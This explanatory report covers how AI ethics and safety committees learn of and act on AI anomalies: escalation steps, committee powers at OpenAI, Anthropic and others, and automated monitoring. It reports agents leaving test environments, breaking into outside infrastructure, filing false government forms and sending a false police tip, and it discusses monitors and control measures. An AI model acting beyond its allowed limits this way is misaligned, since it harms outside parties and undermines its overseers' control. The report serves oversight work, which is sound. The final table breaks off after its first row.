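# Ethics committees as oversight bodies for advanced AI: authority, escalation and timely information

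## What an AI ethics committee is and how news of an anomaly reaches it

An AI ethics committee is a standing group that reviews an organisation's AI systems on ethical or safety grounds. Companies that develop AI set up such committees, as do some organisations that only use it. Members typically review a system before its release. Staff may also tell the committee when a system does something its operators did not expect. Depending on its powers, the committee can then give advice, delay a release or call for a stop.

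Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, define an ethics board as "a collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior". This broad definition is based on purpose, so a group can meet it without any power to bind the company or any sure way of finding out what the company's systems are doing. They list six jobs such a board might have: advising the directors, overseeing releases and publications, supporting risk assessments, reviewing how the company manages risk, interpreting its ethics principles, and serving as a contact point for whistleblowers. Incident response is not listed as a separate job, although a board that oversees releases or hears from whistleblowers will come across incidents.

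### Why most of them have "safety" in the name

The leading developers mostly use other names for the bodies that do this work. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of internal safety leaders, and a Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Microsoft is an exception, with a committee on "AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research".

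Subject matter is probably part of the explanation. The SAG's members weigh evidence of catastrophic risk, and OpenAI tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities under its *Preparedness Framework*. Ethics in the everyday sense also includes fairness, privacy and much else. OpenAI had a separate ethics chief, Chloé Bakalar, whose departure CTech reported in 2026.

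The law also uses the word "safety". California's statute on frontier AI, the TFAIA, has a category of "critical safety incidents", and the European Union's code of practice has a "Safety and Security Model Report". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies, uses both terms. A company that must report safety incidents has a reason to give that work to its safety staff.

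A committee's name can affect what its members hear about. If everyone thinks the committee exists to deal with catastrophes, staff can easily justify not telling it when an agent does something small, odd and apparently harmless.

### Four places a committee can sit

An outside advisory board consists of people who do not work for the company. Axon, the American maker of Tasers, had one for its policing technology. The board had eleven members, met officially twice a year and was in contact as needed between meetings.

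An internal staff group answers to the company's management. For example, OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) for one-year terms and also appoints the group's chair.

A committee of the board of directors ranks above management. One example is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), whose remit, according to the OpenAI Foundation, covers safety and security practices across all of OpenAI. When OpenAI made the SSC an independent board committee in 2024, it said company leadership would brief the members on safety evaluations for major releases.

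A separate trust can also appoint a company's directors, as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust does. Such a trust acts mainly through the directors it appoints. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram, also involves a trust, but its trustees appoint the Oversight Board's members rather than Meta's directors.

Whether a committee sits inside or outside the company affects how quickly it gets news. Schuett and colleagues expect outside boards to be more independent but slower to get the information they need. Employees have better networks inside the company and find things out more easily, but senior management can disband their group, and they have less protection if they argue for something unwelcome. Schuett and colleagues also note that many company directors work part-time and rely on the information management gives them.

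### Anomalies, control incidents and near misses

An anomaly is behaviour by an AI system that departs from what its operators expected or allowed, whether or not it did harm. The term is deliberately broad, and many anomalies will turn out to be trivial.

Three American agencies have given a narrower class of events a definition. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is voluntary guidance from the US standards institute, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency. They wrote it mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, meaning AI systems that use tools to pursue a goal with limited human supervision. A control incident, in their definition, is an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator set, either on the task or to keep humans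 in oversight. (The agencies write "SI control incident", after "super intelligence", the US administration's term for advanced AI.)

Those limits may be explicit or implicit, and the event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. An agent that obeys a malicious instruction planted in a web page is therefore following instructions, and the agencies do not treat that as the primary cause of a control incident.

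A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

The word "significant" leaves much to judgement. The agencies ask each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scoring, and they list incident severity scores as an area for future work. For now, two companies could defensibly give the same event quite different grades.

### From detection to enforcement

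Between an anomaly and any action by a committee lie six steps: detection, triage, report, deliberation, decision and enforcement.

Detection means that a person or a piece of software notices an anomaly. OpenAI lists automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators, the press and reviews of activity as ways it may learn of a safety incident. An alert then passes to the next step, perhaps with a transcript of what the agent did. The alert can come long after the event. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its models had got into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reported that three of its models had compromised real systems at three organisations.

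Triage is the first sorting of alerts by seriousness. Engineers or an incident team usually do it, so in practice they decide much of what the committee hears. They judge whether the event qualifies as an incident and how serious it is, then either pass on a graded case or leave an entry in a log.

A report is a written account that safety staff or managers send to the committee. A periodic report goes out on a fixed schedule, such as monthly, whatever has happened. An immediate report follows a particular event and is due within hours or days. Both have precedents at OpenAI. The company's 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* called for a technical team to send the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) "regular reports" on the team's research, evaluations and monitoring. The later framework has a fast track for the SAG to process a report urgently if a risk of severe harm develops quickly.

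Escalation means passing a matter to people with more authority, either under a rule or by judgement. The public documents contain little detail about it. The passage on incidents in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers detection, triage, investigation and reports to outside authorities. Staff are to notify "appropriate internal teams". The passage mentions neither the SAG nor the SSC, though OpenAI's internal response plan may well do so. The federal agencies' ten key practices include separate ones for coordinating with affected parties, notifying government and informing the public, but none of the ten headings concerns telling a committee inside the company.

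The committee's members read the report, question staff and agree on advice or, where they have the power, a ruling. How quickly they can do this depends largely on how soon they can meet. The rules of Meta's Oversight Board require eight weeks' notice for an in-person meeting and two days' notice for a remote one. The two-day rule has an exception for imminent emergencies. Schuett and colleagues warn that a board will not respond adequately to emergencies if it cannot call ad hoc meetings, or can do so only when the company asks.

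Someone other than the committee often makes the decision. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate decides after hearing from the SAG, and the board can reverse the decision. An order then goes to the people who run the system.

Engineers and automatic controls carry out enforcement, which can be very fast. OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Some controls need no instruction. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Detection and enforcement then happen almost together, and any committee hears about the attempt afterwards. This works well for behaviour the classifier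 can recognise, but stopping anything else has to wait for people.

It is also not always clear who is responsible. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists clarifying the responsibilities of AI developers, deployers and users among the open tasks. The incidents at Anthropic show why this matters. Anthropic attributed them to a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner, Irregular, that had left the test environment connected to the internet.

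### One invented event, two routes

Suppose a developer tests an agent every night on a copy of a city's website, where the agent has to apply for a street-trading licence. On 3 March the copy fails to load, so the agent looks for the page elsewhere, finds the city's real site and submits the form there. Nobody repairs the copy, so the agent does the same every night until the test ends on 20 March.

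This is an anomaly under any interpretation. The agent was implicitly limited to the practice copy and left it without being told to, so the event is also a control incident if the developer considers false filings with a public authority significant. If a network filter had blocked the form each time, the event would have been a near miss.

On 5 March an automatic monitor flags the web address. The detection delay, the time between the event and someone in the organisation noticing it, is two days. What happens next depends on how the engineer on duty grades the alert.

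| Step | With an immediate report | With a monthly report |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Monitor flags the live address on 5 March | Monitor flags the live address on 5 March |
| Triage | Engineer grades it a control incident that afternoon | Engineer grades it minor, since the city has not complained, and logs it |
| Report | Safety staff write to the committee on 6 March | Members receive the March report on 8 April, with the event inside a count of minor anomalies |
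| Deliberation | Members hold a call on the morning of 7 March and advise a pause | Members meet on 15 April, and one of them asks about the count |
| Decision | Head of research orders the pause at noon | Head of research agrees to stricter rules for tests |
| Enforcement | Engineers cut the agent's internet access before that night's run | Engineers change the settings for the next test |
| False forms submitted | 4 | 18 |

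On the monthly route, the committee receives its first hint 36 days after the first false form and 19 days after the last, too late to stop any of them. The members can still improve the next test, and someone can apologise to the city. Over half a year, though, the members might see from the monthly counts that agents keep wandering off practice sites, which they couldn't learn from any single alert.

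Immediate reporting removes only some of the delay. If the monitor had not noticed the address until 25 March, a report the next day would also have come after the test ended.

Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model submitted the form on a live State Department website. In May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) covers another case from the same disclosure, in which a model told a police department that it might have information about a homicide.

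According to Hoefer, the model in the police case sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the department heard about it in early October. The detection delay was around two months or more. The notification delay, the time between noticing an event and telling those who must act or know, was probably no more than about two weeks. A strict deadline for immediate reports, running from the moment of discovery, would have shortened only the notification delay.

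A committee needs to learn of a problem while stopping it still helps. Evidence about any real committee therefore has to show whether detection, triage and reporting finish while the behaviour is still going on, or while people can still undo its effects, and whether they leave the members time to act. In the invented case, the agent did one small wrong thing a night, and a few days' delay meant the city had three more forms to throw away. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 worked on the break-in over a weekend, one expert told Fortune (2026). A company spokesperson told the magazine that the SSC was overseeing the review that followed.

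## What the committee may decide and how it has used its powers

A committee's formal powers range from a right to advise to control over who sits on the company's board. A charter, a contract or an agreement with a regulator usually sets them out. At most AI developers, these powers extend little beyond advice. Disputes at Google, Axon and OpenAI have ended with the whole body dissolved or most of its members leaving.

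### From advice to control of the board

Giving advice is the most common power and the weakest. The committee gives its opinion, but someone else decides. A company can ignore the advice without breaking any rule, although members can embarrass it by publishing their advice or resigning.

A right to demand information is slightly stronger, because a release may have to wait while staff gather it. The right does not by itself let the committee stop anything.

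A power of delay lets a committee hold up a release until the company has met some condition or a set time has passed. A veto requires the company to get the committee's consent before it acts, so the members don't have to find out about the plan for themselves. A power to halt is broader because it lets the committee stop activities that didn't need its consent, possibly including a system already in use, but the members have to know about them first.

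The strongest power is appointing and removing directors, because directors can dismiss the chief executive and reverse almost any decision. But it is too slow to be of much use when an AI agent is already misbehaving.

This order is a rough guide, because advisers the chief executive trusts may well change more decisions than a committee that is afraid to use its veto.

### Five choices in setting up a committee

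Schuett and colleagues sort the choices a company has to make about a board into responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making and resources. They reason from the few examples that existed in 2023, so their conclusions about what makes a board effective are informed guesses.

Overseeing releases probably gives a board more leverage than any other responsibility, because the company has to make a decision at that point anyway and can still withhold the release. The board's other responsibilities depend more on goodwill. A board that advises the directors usually can't force them to act, and it needs direct access to them to be of much use. Interpreting the company's ethics principles matters if the interpretations are binding and the principles are public, but otherwise it may be little more than public relations. Helping with risk assessments can even do harm, since other teams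 may check less carefully if they think the board is doing it, even though its part-time members have only taken a quick look. Hearing from whistleblowers gives a board information but no extra authority, and employees have to know about the board and trust it.

A company can sign a contract that makes an outside board's decisions binding, whereas it is much harder to bind a company to the decisions of its own employees. Even with such a contract, the board cannot force the company to comply. The worst legal consequence for the company is liability for breach of contract, and the contract may let the company's directors override a decision, for instance if they reach the same voting majority as the board did. Schuett and colleagues expected few companies to accept a binding outside board, and the only example they could cite in 2023 was Meta's Oversight Board.

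Membership affects a board's power mainly through who appoints and removes members. A company that fills every vacancy can change a board's direction over the years without amending its charter. A board can prevent this by choosing its own new members. Schuett and colleagues also recommend that removing a member require a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct, and that no member be removed over a decision the company disliked. Members' seniority matters more for a board that can only advise, since it relies on people taking it seriously.

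Voting rules can determine whether a board acts at all. If seven members of a ten-member board are present, a majority of those present is four votes. A majority of all members is six, so two of the seven can block a decision, and two-thirds of all members is seven, so a single objector can. Schuett and colleagues warn that high thresholds can bias a board towards inaction. A deadlocked board holds up a release if the company needs its approval, but lets the release through if the company can proceed unless the board objects. At OpenAI, management appoints the chair of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), who makes any final decisions for the group, so deadlock is less of a danger there than a chair who agrees with management too easily.

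A committee's resources include money, information and outside expertise. A company that pays a board directly can use the money as leverage. Meta reduced this risk by funding its Oversight Board's trust several years in advance, with an annual budget of $20 million. Axon paid each member of its board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting, or $15,000 in a usual year of two meetings. That is too little to fund much independent investigation. Boards can also hire auditors or other experts, but the company may already have consulted the same people.

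### The mandates compared

Anthropic divides control of its board between a trust and its shareholders. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust has room for five trustees with no financial stake in the company, and it can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the choice of the other three directors. It is less clear who would make the final decision on releasing a powerful but dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that management defer to the board on this.

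*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the May 2025 version of Anthropic's safety policy. Under that version, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" receive reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, and share their decisions with the board and the trust. The board also approves the policy, and the company consults the trust on changes to it. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this version with one that no longer commits it to pause unilaterally, so the board and the trust can no longer hold management to that commitment.

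Google DeepMind has a Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews projects against Google's AI principles, and an AGI Safety Council, which deals with extreme risks from future systems. Schuett and colleagues say that an older DeepMind body, the Institutional Review Committee, played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, the company's system for predicting protein structures. It is hard to tell how much power the present councils have. The company's safety framework refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", and Stelling and colleagues could not establish whether these bodies advise or oversee.

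The data ethics committee at West Midlands Police, in England, is of a different kind, because the force mostly uses data tools and does not develop frontier models. The committee's members, who all come from outside the force, review its data projects and publish their advice before the chief constable decides.

| Body | Who chooses its members | What it can do | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
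| OpenAI's SAG | OpenAI's management | Assess risks and recommend safeguards | The chief executive or a delegate, unless the SSC or the board steps in |
| OpenAI's SSC | The OpenAI Foundation's board, from among its directors | Demand reports, require safeguards and halt releases | The SSC, within "safety and security" |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The founders helped to choose the first trustees | Appoint and remove four of seven directors, and comment on safety policy | The trust, for those four seats |
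| Anthropic's board | The trust chooses four directors and shareholders choose three | Approve the safety policy and receive reports on models | Unclear for individual releases |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Google DeepMind's management | Review projects and the response to dangerous capabilities | Not public |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Trustees, whom Meta appoints | Overrule Meta on individual pieces of content | The Oversight Board, for those decisions |
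| West Midlands Police data ethics committee | The police and crime commissioner and the force | Advise on data projects | The chief constable |

Meta's Oversight Board has the strongest power of any body in the table and one of the narrowest remits. It can order Meta to restore a Facebook post, but that power gives it no authority over the AI models Meta builds.

### OpenAI's agreement with California

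OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In 2025 it turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but it revised the plan after pressure from the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The new terms are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed that October in return for the state's promise not to object. Delaware obtained very similar commitments, listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

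At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate decides by default, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Under the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, they also decide whether to accept any remaining risk. OpenAI says its leadership can also decide without the SAG, which cannot "filibuster".

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can overrule that decision. Under the memorandum, it can require extra safeguards, up to halting the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release, the SAG recommends it and the chief executive agrees. The SSC had less power when it became an independent committee of the board. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes a power to delay releases until safety concerns are addressed, which the SSC would exercise "along with the full board".

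The memorandum also provides for a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. This appears to amount to a veto over whatever counts as "safety and security", and the dispute is about what that term covers. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigned against the restructuring, complains that OpenAI has never published its interpretation of the term. The contract goes to the attorney general, and the board resolution of September 2024 that set out the SSC's authority is not public either.

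The memorandum describes the committee as "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" of OpenAI in developing and deploying models. This could mean only that the SSC approves general procedures and individual releases, or it could also give the committee a say over a risky training run, a test with safeguards switched off or a military contract. Not For Private Gain asks, for example, whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. The difference matters for the break-in at Hugging Face, which came out of internal testing and involved no release.

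The attorney general has some means of protecting these powers. Disputes over the memorandum go to a court in San Francisco, and neither side can end it alone. OpenAI's nonprofit must notify the state before making any material change to the SSC's authority. It does not need the state's permission, but removing the power to halt releases would probably breach the memorandum. Only the state and OpenAI are parties to it, so an employee or a worried outsider would have to persuade the attorney general to act.

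Not For Private Gain points out that by September 2026 OpenAI had not updated its *Preparedness Framework* to reflect the restructuring. The framework still described the board's power to reverse a decision, but not the SSC's power to halt a release. When OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, it called the *Preparedness Framework* the "foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer framework, not the older one, exposes the company to penalties under California's TFAIA, and according to Not For Private Gain it leaves out the SAG's responsibility for judging whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. The SAG's role therefore rests largely on a voluntary policy.

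### Board oversight at twelve companies

Few other developers promise even this much. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Companies could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. A score of 10% meant that the company barely acknowledged the point, and 90% meant that it covered it in comprehensive detail. One researcher scored the criteria on governance, and two others then reviewed all the scores for consistency.

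OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver each scored 90% for oversight by a risk committee of the board. Anthropic came third with 25%, because its board received reports but had no dedicated risk committee. The other nine companies scored 10% or less. On having a further oversight body outside the board, Anthropic scored 75% for its trust, Google DeepMind scored 10%, and the other ten companies scored 0%.

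OpenAI also scored highest on advisory committees, with 90% for the SAG. It scored only 50% on whether anyone can effectively challenge management, partly because its leadership can decide without the SAG. The median score for a dedicated risk committee at management level was zero. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, was the exception with 90%, though SaferAI had helped write its framework.

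For risk governance overall, Anthropic scored 49%, G42 38% and OpenAI 35%, and the median was 20%. A company that adopted the best commitment among the twelve companies on each governance criterion would have scored 75%, so Stelling and colleagues think the low scores reflect choices more than a lack of known methods.

These scores rate written commitments. Naver's 90% is based on a provision that its board or risk management committee makes the final decisions, but it doesn't show whether the committee has ever refused anything. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it publishes. They also assessed only the frameworks, so OpenAI's 90% does not reflect the stronger powers in the California memorandum.

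### Google, Axon and OpenAI's board in 2023

Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in 2019, with eight members and plans for four meetings a year. Employees petitioned against including a controversial member, and Alessandro Acquisti, an appointee, publicly withdrew in protest at how Google had set the council up. The company shut it down a week after the announcement, before it could use whatever powers it had. Schuett and colleagues conclude from the episode that choosing the first members badly can threaten a board's survival.

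In 2022 Axon announced, without first consulting its ethics board, that it planned to develop drones with Tasers for use in schools. Nine of the board's eleven members resigned, saying that most of the board had advised only weeks earlier against even a narrow police trial of such drones. Axon put the project on hold at around the same time, so the resignations may have achieved something that the advice had not. But members can resign only once, and their departure effectively ended the board. Later that year Axon set up an Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, which gives feedback on a limited number of products.

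On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors used their power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Employees revolted, investors put the company under heavy pressure, and Altman returned four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about AI safety. An advisory board has less power than those directors had, and could perhaps expect to lose a similar dispute.

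The directors had a legal right to dismiss Altman, but the employees and investors the company depended on refused to accept the decision, so no court had to overturn it. The case is a poor guide to smaller interventions, since staff who would leave over the dismissal of a chief executive might tolerate a month's delay to a product. Still, any committee at OpenAI considering a drastic order now has this precedent to weigh.

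### Two formal delays

The best evidence of a committee successfully using its power over releases comes from Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the SSC. Testifying in the trial of *Musk v. Altman*, he said that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, he said, members had delayed a model by asking for information or more data before their final review. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the testimony, also reports him saying that the committee met no pushback.

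If Kolter is right, the committee's questions have delayed more releases than its formal requests have. That makes sense for a body that reviews a model shortly before release, because a company in a hurry has a reason to answer quickly and members can ask questions without accusing anyone.

The public does not know which models were involved, how long the delays lasted or what worried the committee. The lack of pushback could mean that management respects the SSC, or that the members have asked only for things management was willing to give, such as a little more time for testing. Kolter was also describing his own committee. Even so, this is sworn testimony about specific uses of a power, which is more than the public has for most of the committees in the table.

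### Who paused Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra, an unreleased model. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had not previously paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* suggested the pause might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its cyber abilities.

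OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which a model reaches if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI had committed to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It paused activities involving the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

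Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gave a fuller account. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Not For Private Gain reports that the run restarted on 28 August.

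Both announcements use "we" when describing these decisions, and neither mentions the SAG or the SSC. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that Jakob Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was among those who briefed reporters. Since the framework leaves such decisions to management, the public evidence suggests that management made them, probably with advice from the SAG, under a rule the company had written for itself. There is no public evidence that the SSC ordered them.

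The framework calls for a halt to "further development", but OpenAI let some training and testing of Astra continue under the new controls. A committee could have ruled on this. Continuing can be defended because the evidence was preliminary and the company was putting safeguards in place as it went. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI should have specified the safeguards before any model came near the threshold, as it had said it would, instead of improvising them. OpenAI did not say in either announcement whether anyone had asked the SSC if a partial pause was enough.

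Smaller decisions to stop work now fall to on-call employees, who can act faster than any committee. Under the monitoring rules that OpenAI set out in August, an alert about a critical security boundary goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity.

The next delay was similar. On 28 September OpenAI announced that it was holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), researchers inside the company had raised the concerns that led to the delay. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on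 releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) also describes the delay as the company's choice.

Management appears to have made this decision too. The SSC may have played a part in private, since Kolter's testimony suggests that requests for more data are fairly common, and such a request would not necessarily have become public. But neither Astra decision is a known use of the committee's powers. The decisions do show that OpenAI's management will sometimes stop without an order. That is good for safety, but it is still unclear what would happen if the SSC wanted a halt and management did not.

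### Directors who sit on both boards

That question depends partly on the committee's members, who are all directors of the foundation. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain complained that every director of the foundation except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The committee's other members were therefore all helping to run the business they were supposed to restrain. By then OpenAI had added two more directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Each runs a company that is a significant customer of OpenAI.

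Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, thinks the settlement with the states offers better protection than the earlier proposals did, but she worries about directors with two roles. "It's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits," she told Stokel-Walker. OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters, a Californian news organisation, asked it for details of safeguards for the foundation's independence after the restructuring.

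The memorandum deals with the overlap in several ways. On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits. The chair of the SSC may not be a director of the company, but can attend all meetings of its board and committees and receives the information its directors regularly get. Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training on their duties to each, provided by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. Only the foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them.

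California and Delaware also required OpenAI to name, within a year of the restructuring, a second director who would sit only on the foundation's board. Not For Private Gain criticised OpenAI for not having named one after ten months. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI, joined the foundation's board that September. According to Stokel-Walker, he is a non-voting observer on the company's board, so his appointment appears to meet the requirement about a month before the deadline.

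With Christiano's arrival, Kolter is no longer the only foundation director without a vote at the company. The others still have roles at both the foundation and the company, and their duty to consider only the mission is hard to check from outside, because a director who approves a risky release can always say that it serves the mission. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) had called the settlement "a substantial improvement" on OpenAI's original plan but still contrary to the charity's purpose.

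Having directors who sit only on the foundation's board does not remove every financial interest either, because the foundation's charitable work depends on the value of its stake in the company. It owns about 26%, which was worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring and close to $200 billion by September 2026. If the SSC halted an important release and the company's value fell by a tenth, the foundation could have about $20 billion less to give away.

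## How anomalies are detected, sorted and passed upward

A committee can act only on problems that reach it. At a large AI developer, software picks out most of the suspicious behaviour, and staff decide which alerts to pass on. Both steps miss some serious cases, and catching more of them usually means more false alarms.

### Where alerts come from

Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that leading developers had come to rely almost entirely on AI to monitor models in test environments. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that Painter attributed this to the volume of data.

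OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers. The first is activation probes, which look for telltale patterns in a model's internal calculations. The other three are a model that reviews the agent's behaviour, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, in that order, after which human staff respond. The layers are probably ordered by how much computing they need, since a probe needs little enough to run on everything and a full investigation needs too much.

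In March 2026, OpenAI published figures for an earlier version. According to IT Brief UK, a trade news site, the company had monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations, or fewer than one in 10,000, triggered moderate-severity alerts, and many of those came from staff testing the system. None triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserved for rare and more serious problems such as coherent scheming. The monitor had also flagged every interaction that employees reported separately. That is encouraging, but it is only weak evidence of how the monitor handles behaviour that is hard to see, because employees mostly report what they notice easily.

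Employees are still useful because they can notice something odd that nobody thought to write a rule for. Users can submit support tickets or reporting forms. NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend a channel for affected outsiders to report control incidents, but outsiders must first realise that an AI system was involved.

Staff can also search old records, as Anthropic did when it reviewed its cybersecurity tests. This can turn up cases that every monitor missed, although usually too late to stop them. There may be many such cases. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed in 2026 that models had escaped from test environments, and many researchers at the companies told reporters that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes could have happened over the summer, Johnson writes. These figures are speculation, but good monitoring would narrow the range.

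Organisations that use AI but don't develop it often have less information for detecting anomalies, because they may see what a model writes and does but not its internal activity. NIST (2026) held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after release and reviewed the literature. It found repeated calls for more guidance on methods, including incident monitoring. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) advises organisations to assume that incidents are inevitable and to strengthen detection. It warns that an organisation that cannot tell how far an incident has spread may suspend far more than it needs to.

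### What counts as an incident

Someone then has to decide what kind of event the alert is about. NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the problem, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or information is the target.

An agent that breaks into another company's servers causes both a control incident and a security incident. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment, or moves a robot arm when it shouldn't, may cause only a control incident, which a security team looking for intrusions could easily overlook. OpenAI has separate response plans for AI safety incidents and cybersecurity incidents, so its staff need to know which plan applies, or who leads if both do.

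The federal definition of a control incident doesn't require harm to outsiders. But four days after the guidance came out, an NSA press release (2026) described control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. An engineer who had read only the press release might not report an escape that affected only the company's own test machines.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines an incident by its effects, as an event that caused real-world harm or could have done so. Incidents that caused no harm are near misses. If an agent escapes its test environment but does no damage, the escape is a near miss under this definition but can be a full control incident under the federal one. If a committee asks to hear about incidents at once and near misses monthly, the choice of definition could delay news of the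 escape by weeks.

### Severity levels and triggers

A severity level is an estimate of how bad an event is. Organisations often use it to decide who hears about the event and how soon. A trigger is a condition that requires immediate escalation, whatever the estimated severity.

*When should an AI incident trigger an international response* sets out a procedure in which staff first check for a few triggers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, removal of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and loss of control by the developer. Staff escalate any of these before harm is confirmed, because there is little time to intervene and no single organisation can see the whole risk. For other events, staff ask whether the event is part of a wider pattern and then grade the harm on a five-level scale.

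The procedure is meant for governments, but a company could follow the same order with its own committee. The main advantage is that an engineer doesn't have to predict the consequences of a strange event within the first hour. But the engineer still has to recognise the trigger, and a loss of control may at first look like a badly configured network.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, calls for an automatic circuit breaker when loss of control is accidental and for measures that escalate in steps when it is adversarial. Staff may not know at first which they are facing, so it seems sensible to let the circuit breaker act in both cases and to work out the cause afterwards.

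NIST, NSA and CISA similarly recommend a written control policy with planned responses to defined scenarios, infrastructure to enforce the policy automatically, and drills. According to Johnson, the guidance calls for executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they know the relevant risks. This brings serious cases to top management, but an ethics committee hears about them only if the company also notifies it.

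OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does not add the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) to that list. It mentions the SSC only once, in the section on revising the framework, where OpenAI promises to present the committee with material updates. The published rules therefore do not ensure that the SSC learns of an agent's escape.

The SSC can demand reports under the California memorandum, but its members need a reason to ask. OpenAI's staff misjudged alerts connected with the July break-in, and the company has since revised its escalation protocol.

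### A million runs a month

Rare events are hard to monitor even with good software. Suppose a developer runs its agents a million times a month and ten runs involve something serious. A monitor catches 90% of the serious runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Staff then triage the alerts, keeping 80% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones.

| Stage | Serious runs | Harmless runs | Share that are serious |
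|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
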